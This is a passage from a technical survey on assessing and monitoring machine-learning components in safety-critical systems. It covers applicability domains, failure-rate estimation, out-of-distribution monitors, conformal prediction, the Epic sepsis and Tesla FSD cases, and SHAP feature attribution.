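Askenazi, Lazar and Grinberg (2023), in *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science*, first drew a hull around the 5% of materials that their model predicted best. The errors inside were no smaller than those outside, because the hull also took in badly predicted materials that lay between the good ones. They then searched for the hull with the lowest value of

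F = −N + Σ f(eᵢ)

where N is the number of materials inside and eᵢ is the error for material i. The penalty f is 0 for errors below a tolerance T and exp(h·e) above it, so it grows steeply with the error at a rate set by h. A low F means that the hull contains many materials and few bad predictions.

One of Askenazi and colleagues' six data sets covered 5,250 oxides with the perovskite crystal structure, and the model predicted the width of the repeating unit. The average error was 0.026 Å overall and 0.015 Å inside the hull. The largest error was 1.05 Å outside the hull and 0.12 Å inside. These figures appear to include materials that were used to shape the hull, which would make the hull look more effective than it is. For the 20% of materials held back, the errors appear only in plots, but almost all the large ones lie outside the hull.

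The exception was a data set on perovskite band gaps, where errors were as common inside the hull as outside. Askenazi and colleagues suggest that the band gap depends on properties missing from the model's features. If so, no boundary based on those features could separate good predictions from bad. They also found a simple alternative to the hull, which was to select oxides using two chemical rules of thumb, that the electric charges balance and the atoms fit together well. Predictions for the selected oxides had an average error of 0.018 Å and a largest error of 0.11 Å.

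Hulls have further drawbacks. The available software handled at most five dimensions, so Askenazi and colleagues had to reduce each data set to five features or combinations of features. A hull also has no holes, so if the training points form a ring, the hull includes the empty middle, as *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out.

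They use kernel density estimation instead. This method places a small bump on each training point and adds the bumps together, so the total is high where training data are plentiful. For a new input x, they calculate

d = 1 − (density at x) / (highest density at any training point)

Their bumps have a limited width, so d is exactly 1 when no training point is near. An input is inside the domain if d is below a cutoff, which they choose by comparing d with errors on data the model hasn't seen. They count a prediction as good if its error is smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean.

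Results for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, varied widely. On a data set about how atoms diffuse through metals, only 4% of predictions inside the domain were bad, compared with about 87% outside, a figure calculated from the precision and recall that Schultz and colleagues report. For steel strength, radiation damage to steel and superconductors, the cutoff with the best standard score accepted nearly every prediction, 26% to 38% of which were bad. Schultz and colleagues recommend a stricter cutoff in such cases, although this also rejects more good predictions. The overall error rates are higher than a user would normally see because the tests included whole clusters of materials that the model had never trained on.

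They report much better scores when they sort the predictions into ten groups by d and classify whole groups. In 16 of 20 combinations of model and data set, the cutoff separated good groups from bad ones perfectly. But they fitted the cutoff to the same ten groups, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting.

One of their checks shows that a model can perform badly even where its training data are dense. They shuffled the correct answers in a data set, so that the features no longer predicted anything. The training points were as dense as before, but the model did worse than guessing the mean even where d was low. The emergency-descent controller likewise failed from some starting altitudes that its training had covered well. Density is useful only after someone has compared it with errors, and that comparison can go out of date if the component changes. *Machine Learning Materials Properties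 with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies the method to models of 33 properties, so that each new prediction is labelled as inside or outside the domain.

### From an envelope to a failure rate

An operator usually wants one more number, the probability that the component will fail on the next input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the set of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

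λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the probability of failure in that cell and λ is the overall failure rate. The values of Opᵢ are the operational profile. The table applies the formula to the runway-light detector, with each visibility band as one large cell and an invented winter profile.

| Visibility | Failure rate | Usual share | Contribution | Winter share | Contribution |
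|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 m | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35 points | 40% | 0.20 points |
| 500 to 1,000 m | 3% | 25% | 0.75 points | 30% | 0.90 points |
| Below 500 m | 20% | 5% | 1.00 points | 30% | 6.00 points |
| All approaches | | | 2.1% | | 7.1% |

The failure rate more than triples in winter, although the detector and its envelope haven't changed. With separate rates for each cell, the engineer can recalculate the total for a new season without new tests and work out how much change the operator can accept. If the other two bands keep their usual ratio to each other, the overall failure rate stays below 5% as long as less than about 20% of approaches take place below 500 m.

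Zhao and colleagues use much smaller cells, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They demonstrate the method on a public challenge in which a network classifies points in a square by colour. The closest pair of points with different colours is 0.004013 apart, so they make each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 cells. They estimate Opᵢ by kernel density estimation. To estimate the failure rate λᵢ, they run the network on random points in the cell and count the wrong answers. If a cell contains points of both colours, they cautiously set λᵢ to 1.

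Many cells contain no labelled point, so Zhao and colleagues take the network's majority answer in those cells as correct. A cell that the network consistently gets wrong will then count as almost perfect, and the results suggest that this matters.

| Data set | Error on test data | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
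| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Zhao and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile. If so, the test error is already a fair estimate of λ, and the two columns should roughly agree. But they differ almost tenfold when data are sparse, which is when empty cells should be most common. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the networks' robustness to small changes. They also admit that the majority vote is a strong assumption if the network has regions of very poor performance, and they suggest paying people to label inputs there.

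Their upper confidence limit for the public challenge is also inconsistent with the variance they report. They give a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. That variance means a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and their own formula then gives an upper limit of about 0.88%. Either the table lists standard deviations under the wrong heading or the published limits are too tight.

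### Objections to the cell model

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A square needs 62,500 cells of this size, a cube needs 15.6 million, and a photograph has thousands of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues reply that an engineer can rank the cells by how often they occur in use and test only the most common ones. For two sets of small images, they first compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs, they tested 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each, or about 43 hours.

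Zhao and colleagues suggest assigning untested cells either the worst-case failure rate, which is 1, or the average rate of the tested cells. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, the worst case adds a percentage point to λ, so the method can't show that a component fails less than once in 100 inputs. The average avoids this but assumes that a component does as well in rare conditions as in common ones, which would be badly wrong for the runway-light detector.

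The calculation also treats the estimates for different cells as independent. Zhao and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify, but say that other cell-based reliability models do the same and that the result is still a useful first approximation. The assumption matters more for the confidence limit than for the estimate. With 62,500 equally common cells and independent errors of equal size, the error in the average is 250 times smaller than the error in one cell. If all the cells were wrong in the same direction, it wouldn't shrink at all. Random sampling within each cell gives independent errors, but the errors are correlated when a cluster of neighbouring empty cells is wrongly labelled.

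The operational profile is uncertain. Developers often collect equal numbers of examples of each class, however common each class is in use, and future use may differ from past use. Zhao and colleagues argue that estimating the profile needs only unlabelled inputs, which are far cheaper than labelled ones. Engineers can take unlabelled inputs from earlier products or simulations, and update the profile from live data once the component is in service. This argument is convincing for visibility at an airport, which weather stations have recorded for decades, but less so for a new kind of product. For language-model agents, it is hard even to list the tasks that people will give them.

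Most of these difficulties remain open, and Zhao and colleagues present the model as preliminary. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the model with changes meant to help it scale, and tries it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The paper also connects the component's failure rate to a safety target for the whole system, from which an engineer would get the required value of λ.

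### What a run without failures can show

If a component has a good record, the engineer may have no failures to count. The calculation used for the flight controller's flawless descents still gives an upper limit on the failure rate p. After n independent trials without a failure, the limit at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For the controller's 50 descents, it gives 6%, close to the exact 5.8%.

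The number of trials needed rises in proportion to the reliability claimed. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing one below one in a million takes about 3 million. An airport with 100 approaches a day would need about 82 years to provide 3 million trials. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 trials in total.

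These trials must also follow the operational profile, so claims about rare conditions require far more of them. Showing a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 for visibility below 500 m alone would take 3,000 approaches in such visibility, or about 60,000 approaches in all if those conditions occur as often as usual.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials if they have other evidence. Zhao and colleagues note that a verifier may be able to prove that a network makes no mistakes in part of a cell, so that only the rest of the cell needs to count as unsafe. Adaptive sampling can also help if there is a trustworthy simulator. With recorded data alone, the rule of three determines how many trials are needed, and the result applies only to the component that produced the data. Retraining creates a different component, so engineers have to start counting trials again from zero unless they can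 argue that the old results carry over.

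## Observation in operation: declared limits, monitors and failures in the field

A failure rate measured on recorded data holds only while the component operates under the conditions in those records. In service, nobody chooses its inputs, and the correct answer may arrive late or never. Engineers therefore write down in advance the conditions under which the component may operate. They also add a monitor, which runs alongside the component and signals when its output may be unsafe to use.

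### Declaring the region

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of an ODD into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the surroundings, such as weather or the brightness and blur of an image. Operational parameters, such as altitude and angle of attack, describe what the aircraft is doing. System health parameters specify whether the component must keep working after a sensor fails or a control surface is damaged. A detector that works well with a clean lens may fail with a dirty one, so a declaration that omits system health leaves out important conditions that can affect performance.

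They also classify the data a component can receive in service. The examples below come from their take-off envelope, in which the model inside the component covers Mach 0 to 0.4 at altitudes of 0 ft and above.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the region | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
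| Infeasible corner case | A corner that cannot occur in practice | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the region | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | An outside point that a data error moves inside | The same point with its altitude recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Within every declared range, but belongs outside | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

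(The paper's definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its limit, which would include every edge case. The table follows its examples instead.)

The same point can fall into different categories for the model and for the component around it. A take-off at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 ft below sea level is an outlier for the model, which was trained on no data from that region, but a feasible corner case for the component. The component must therefore accept this input but handle it without the model, for instance by passing it to a conventional program.

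The novelty example shows how a missing parameter can make a model respond as if to a different flight condition. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, which a model without a temperature reading can't take into account. In the example, the model responds to Mach 0.3 as it should to Mach 0.225. That gap is only illustrative, because the air at 14,000 ft would have to be about 190 °C for temperature alone to produce it. An extra 30 °C lowers the Mach number by about 5%.

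### What the standards cover

Kaakai and colleagues wrote their paper to support a joint standard by SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that develop aviation standards. The standard, called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, was still a draft in February 2023. It describes a process for developing machine-learning components and getting them approved. A regulator can accept such a standard as a way of meeting its rules, though the standard is not law.

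The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021. In March 2024 it extended the guidance to systems that make decisions under human oversight, and in November 2025 it invited comments on its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study for the agency, recommends deriving data requirements from the operational design domain (ODD) before collecting data, then using the trained model's behaviour to correct the data set.

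Checking whether a data set meets those requirements is harder. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect how complete and representative a data set is, and no method it tested could isolate even a few of them. The results always needed expert interpretation. Developers can therefore define an ODD precisely and still be unsure whether their data cover it.

For road vehicles, ISO 34503 (2023) gives a common structure for describing an ODD in terms of the road and its surroundings, environmental conditions, and moving objects such as other traffic. The standard doesn't set a minimum success rate for components within that domain. It applies mainly to systems that do the driving themselves within their ODD, which leaves out most systems that a driver must supervise constantly.

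### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest monitor checks the declared limits directly. Many airports measure visibility along the runway, so a monitor could reject the runway-light detector's output whenever visibility is below 500 m. With the success rates given earlier, this would cut the detector's failure rate from 2.1% of all approaches to about 1.2% of those it still handled. The pilot would have to find the lights unaided on the other 5% of approaches.

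Many conditions have no such sensor, so engineers also use out-of-distribution detectors, which score how unlike the training data an input appears. One common score comes from the classifier's own confidence. If a network gives class i the raw score zᵢ, its stated probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest probability is below a threshold. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, as the density measure for materials models did. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, the remaining 5% would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average.

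Joris Guérin and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) that a monitor should detect the component's errors, whether or not the input is familiar. Suppose the runway-light detector, trained only on daylight images, handles 900 approaches by day and 100 at night, and misses the lights in 45 by day and 20 at night. A monitor that rejected all the night images and no others would be a perfect out-of-distribution detector, but it would prevent only 20 of the 65 failures and would reject 80 correct outputs. The runway-light detector would still miss the lights in 5% of the approaches the monitor accepted.

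In experiments on standard image data sets, Guérin and colleagues found that excellent out-of-distribution detection scores could give a false impression of safety and did not reliably identify the monitor that was best at catching errors. Engineers should therefore judge a monitor by the errors it catches and the correct outputs it rejects.

Unfamiliarity is still a useful warning. An error detector needs examples of errors to learn from or to set its threshold, and there are none for an untested condition. A correct output in such a condition may also be luck, so an engineer might reasonably prefer to reject it.

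Some detectors are also poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, examines detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence or internal features. A network trained only to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat if the picture contains the features it uses to separate the two. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more training data do not remove the problem, because the network never learned what makes an image unfamiliar.

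Novelty and inlier data are harder still to catch. Kaakai and colleagues note that if a monitor could recognise novelty data, engineers would already have added the relevant parameter to the ODD. They suggest checking whether the output is within a plausible range, which catches only errors large enough to push it outside. For inliers they suggest comparing independent inputs. For example, if a scaling error turned an altitude of 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft, a second altimeter with its own data processing would expose it.

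### Split conformal prediction

The scores above have no fixed relation to the probability of an error. Split conformal prediction takes almost any score and produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It works in four steps:

1. Set aside n examples with known answers that played no part in training. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each one a score sᵢ that is higher when the component does worse. For a component that estimates distance, sᵢ can be |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|, the gap between the true distance and the estimate.
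3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input x, include every answer whose score would be at most q. For the distance estimate, this gives the interval f(x) ± q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 40 m, the component reports each distance as its estimate plus or minus 40 m.

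The guarantee is that

P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

and the proof rests on symmetry. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th calibration score. The argument assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the data, which makes the method attractive for components that engineers can't analyse.

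But 90% is an average over all inputs. Suppose a tenth of approaches take place in fog, and the interval contains the true distance in 95% of clear approaches but only 45% of foggy ones. The overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%

The guarantee holds exactly, yet in fog the interval is wrong more often than right.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, so that foggy approaches get their own, wider interval. At 90% coverage, each group needs at least nine calibration examples. With only eight, step 3 would require the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to be infinitely wide. A stable result requires many more examples, and someone must first identify fog as a group that matters. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021) that no method can guarantee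 useful coverage at every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

Engineers may also misread the guarantee when they use the sets to decide whether a component should abstain. Suppose a classifier with two possible labels returns both half the time, and the engineer passes those cases to a person. Sets with both labels are always correct, so overall coverage reaches 90% even if the single-label sets are correct only 80% of the time. The component would then be wrong in one of every five cases it handled alone.

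The symmetry argument also fails when conditions change, as the falling coverage of the Telegram classifier described earlier illustrates.

### Handing over in time

After an alarm, something else has to take control. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a simpler one, whose behaviour engineers can verify, serves as a backup. A decision module tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. The system can then stay safe even if the complex controller fails in ways nobody anticipated, provided that the module switches early enough.

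In the simulation section's example, where a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, the backup controller can simply brake. At 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop. If the monitor and the switch together take half a second, the car travels another 10 m before it starts braking, so the alarm must come at least 35 m from the wall.

A human backup needs more room. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react covers 30 m before braking begins and needs 55 m in all. If fog limits visibility to 40 m, an alert issued only when a stationary vehicle comes into view is 15 m too late, however accurately the component recognises the vehicle. A useful monitor has to react to the fog itself, and either warn the driver beforehand or slow the car. With 40 m of visibility, this driver could stop in time from at most 16 m/s.

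### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and prompt antibiotics improve a patient's chances of survival. Epic Systems, a US medical-records software company, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

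Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured its accuracy as the probability that it would score a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not, which would be 0.5 for random scores. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

| Outcome at the alert threshold | Hospital stays |
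|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert, and patient developed sepsis | 843 |
| No alert, but patient developed sepsis | 1,709 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. Many correct alerts added little, because only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 alerts.

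Wong and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Epic's mainly to timing, since they excluded scores from after the onset of sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Fahad Kamran and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same university, supports this explanation. Accuracy was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, a test that doctors order when they already suspect a serious infection. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs that doctors had begun to act.

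The important undeclared limit was therefore the stage of illness at which the score was useful. The model's performance also depended on the patients. During the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily alerts at 24 US hospitals rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so the rate per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because of the surge in alerts. In effect, the staff monitored the model by noticing how many alerts it produced. In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

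Michigan's records include every stay, so the error rates have a known denominator. The result still comes from one hospital, and the records cannot show how many patients would have lived or died without the alerts. Estimating that would require comparing similar patients treated with and without them.

### Tesla's driver assistance in fog and glare

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021, the company began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added a monitor, which it calls a degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether that monitor detects poor visibility and warns drivers in time.

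NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, the monitor failed to recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

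Tesla began work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA noted that in April 2025 Tesla had announced a new way of processing camera signals, which the company said eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the improved monitor or which vehicles had it.

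NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, in effect asks for FSD's performance envelope. It requests the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks which conditions the monitor cannot recognise, and how many correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections two versions of it produced. Guérin and colleagues' argument requires these figures. The letter also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking, and whether they caused the monitor to miss more hazards. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. The investigation was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

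Tesla's owner's manuals warn that poor visibility can impair its driver assistance, so the company had partly declared the limit. But NHTSA's letter lists public statements that contradict such a limit, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed a warning about degraded performance from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. If NHTSA's concerns prove correct, the main failure was in monitoring, because the handover to the driver, who was the backup controller, came too late or not at all.

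The nine crashes can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody outside Tesla knows how far its cars have driven on FSD in fog or glare. The number of vehicles, 3.2 million, can't replace mileage in the calculation because some owners rarely or never use FSD. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by visibility, so even a full answer would not show how many miles were driven in fog or glare unless somebody matched the journeys to weather records.

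Tesla may also have under-reported crashes, NHTSA believes, because limitations in the company's data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently, as Tesla itself told the agency. NHTSA lists no complaints from vehicle owners in the file for the engineering analysis. It learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory crash reports or the media, and Tesla supplied the other two. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them.

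It is harder to establish what caused a crash than to count how often crashes happen. The July letter covers any crash in poor visibility in which FSD was engaged at some point in the last 15 s. A car at 20 m/s travels 300 m in that time, and the driver may have taken over. Even when FSD stayed engaged, a crash can combine fog, an undetected vehicle, a late alert and an inattentive driver, and the record alone may not show whether changing any one of them would have prevented it. Digital Trends reports that on 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in California and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played any part.

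## Feature attribution: which inputs a decision depends on

A crash record can show that a component lost track of a vehicle without showing which inputs led to the error. Feature attribution methods score each input feature for its contribution to a single output. One of the most widely used is SHAP, the method in the flight-controller study. A SHAP value has an exact definition, but engineers often use it to answer questions that the definition doesn't cover.

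### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the amount that a coalition S would earn by itself. Each member's share is the amount by which that member raises the earnings on joining, averaged over every order in which the group could form. In a group of M members, member i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

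The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The factorials give the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S join before i.

For a trained component, the members are the input features, and v(S) is the average output when only the features in S are known. The attributions then add up to the difference between the component's output and its average output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to this difference, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition. But the proof assumes that v is already defined, so anyone applying the method still has to choose how to calculate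 the output when some features are unknown.

The number of coalitions is 2ᴹ, which is 16 for the flight controller's four inputs and over a million for 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee therefore devised an approximation called Kernel SHAP:

1. Choose a coalition, written as a list z with 1 for each feature present and 0 for each one absent.
2. Keep the present features at their actual values and fill in the absent ones from background data, such as the training records. Run the component on several such inputs and average the outputs.
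3. Repeat for other coalitions.
4. Fit the linear model g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ to these averages. The coefficients φᵢ are the attributions.

In the fit, a coalition with s features present has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for coalitions of one or three and 0.125 for coalitions of two. The formula is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit has to match those two exactly.

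The fit gives the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. To save time, Kernel SHAP normally samples coalitions, with heavily weighted ones more likely to be drawn, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains. LIME, an older method, also fits a weighted linear model, but its weights come from a rule of thumb and don't generally produce Shapley values.

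### Filling in the absent features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small example to show how much step 2 matters. A model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1.

Independent filling draws an absent feature from its overall distribution, while conditional filling draws it only from records that match the features present. The two methods give different averages only when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. Independent filling then sets x₁ to 0 half the time, while conditional filling always sets it to 1.

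| | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Average output, only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Attribution to x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

With two features, each feature's attribution is the average of the gain from adding it first and the gain from adding it second. Under conditional filling, adding x₂ first gives a gain of 0.5 and adding it second gives none, so its attribution is 0.25. The independent values reflect the model, which ignores x₂, whereas the conditional values reflect the data, in which x₂ predicts the output as well as x₁ does.

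Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and used independent filling as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent filling is the right definition, because how an input affects a component's output is a causal question. To answer it, an engineer has to set that input directly while leaving the others unaffected.

However, independent filling runs the component on inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. In the flight controller's descents, altitude falls as time passes, so independent filling would pair late times with high altitudes, a combination that was rare in the network's training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers this a serious flaw, but finds conditional filling no easier to defend because it requires another model of how the features are related.

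Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each method suits a different purpose. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from health-survey data on 25,535 people and left body mass index out of the model. Independent filling gave body mass index an attribution of zero, while conditional filling gave it a share of the credit because it correlates with features the model does use. This share could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses permitted features as stand-ins for a forbidden one.

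Their second test used a model of loan defaults. They set each applicant's features to the average value one at a time, starting with the feature that had the highest attribution, and the predicted risk fell much faster with independent filling. For a linear model, this result is close to a matter of arithmetic. If βᵢ is the weight on feature i and μᵢ is its average, the independent attribution is

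φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

which is exactly how much the output falls when xᵢ is set to μᵢ.

Conditional filling did better in the third test, which used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model tended to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional filling gave some credit to the dropped genes. This helps a researcher who is using the model only to learn about biology. An engineer who needs to know what a component computes should normally prefer independent filling instead. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two methods "a source of controversy".

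### A network that combines three sensors

In their 2024 article, Raz and colleagues imagine a neural network that combines readings from three sensors to assess a situation. Ordinary tests measure how quickly and how well the network performs, but not how it turns the readings into an output. Raz and colleagues suggest applying SHAP so that specialists can check the network against what they know about the field. If SHAP attributed a night-time detection mainly to a daylight camera, for example, a specialist would have good reason to investigate. The article's example is conceptual, with no trained network or numbers.

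Ranking sensors by SHAP attribution can also mislead an engineer about which sensor's errors matter most. Suppose the output is 10a + b, where a and b are angles from two sensors. Angle a is usually 0.1° from its average, and b is usually 5° from its own. By the formula for linear models, their attributions typically have sizes of 1 and 5, so b ranks first. Yet a 1° error changes the output by 10 if it is in a and by only 1 if it is in b. Similarly, altitude had the largest attribution in the flight controller, but false altitude readings often did little harm.

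SHAP splits each output into an average and one term per sensor. The terms change from one input to the next, and SHAP gives no rule for how they change, so Raz and colleagues go too far when they also claim that SHAP "enables the derivation of an analytical expression" that links the inputs to the output.

To see the difference, suppose each of the three sensors reports 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others. One network outputs 1 if at least two sensors report 1, and 0 otherwise. Another outputs the average of the three reports.

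| Reports | Network | Output | Attributions to the three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Majority | 1 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Average | 1 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Majority | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, −1/6 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Average | 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, −1/6 |

When all three sensors report 1, the two networks have identical attributions even though they follow different rules. When the third sensor switches to 0, the first sensor's attribution doubles in the majority network, although its own report hasn't changed.

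In the averaging network, each attribution depends only on that sensor's report, so an engineer could recover the rule from a few examples. Similarly, Van Zijl could rebuild a flight controller from the slopes of its SHAP values because the controller's law was almost linear. Raz and colleagues' claim holds for components of this kind, but not for networks whose inputs interact strongly.

Raz had been more careful in his 2023 workshop slides, where he described SHAP as a way of reverse-engineering a model's output. He also conceded that explainable AI does not examine what happens when important features are absent. That isn't quite true of SHAP, which runs the component with substitute values for absent features. But it averages the results into one score per feature, so an engineer can't tell from the score what would happen if a particular sensor failed.

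### Questions that attributions may answer no better than chance

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, a positive attribution score does not guarantee that the output will rise when the feature rises, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect. People often use attributions to make both predictions.

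Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the background data. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a component's slopes along a line from a reference input to the actual one, is normally complete and linear. So is SHAP with independent filling, its usual form in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling but have not proved it.

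The theorem also assumes that some background data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the component could be any of a wide range of piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. Two single-input models are enough to show the problem.

| Input | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

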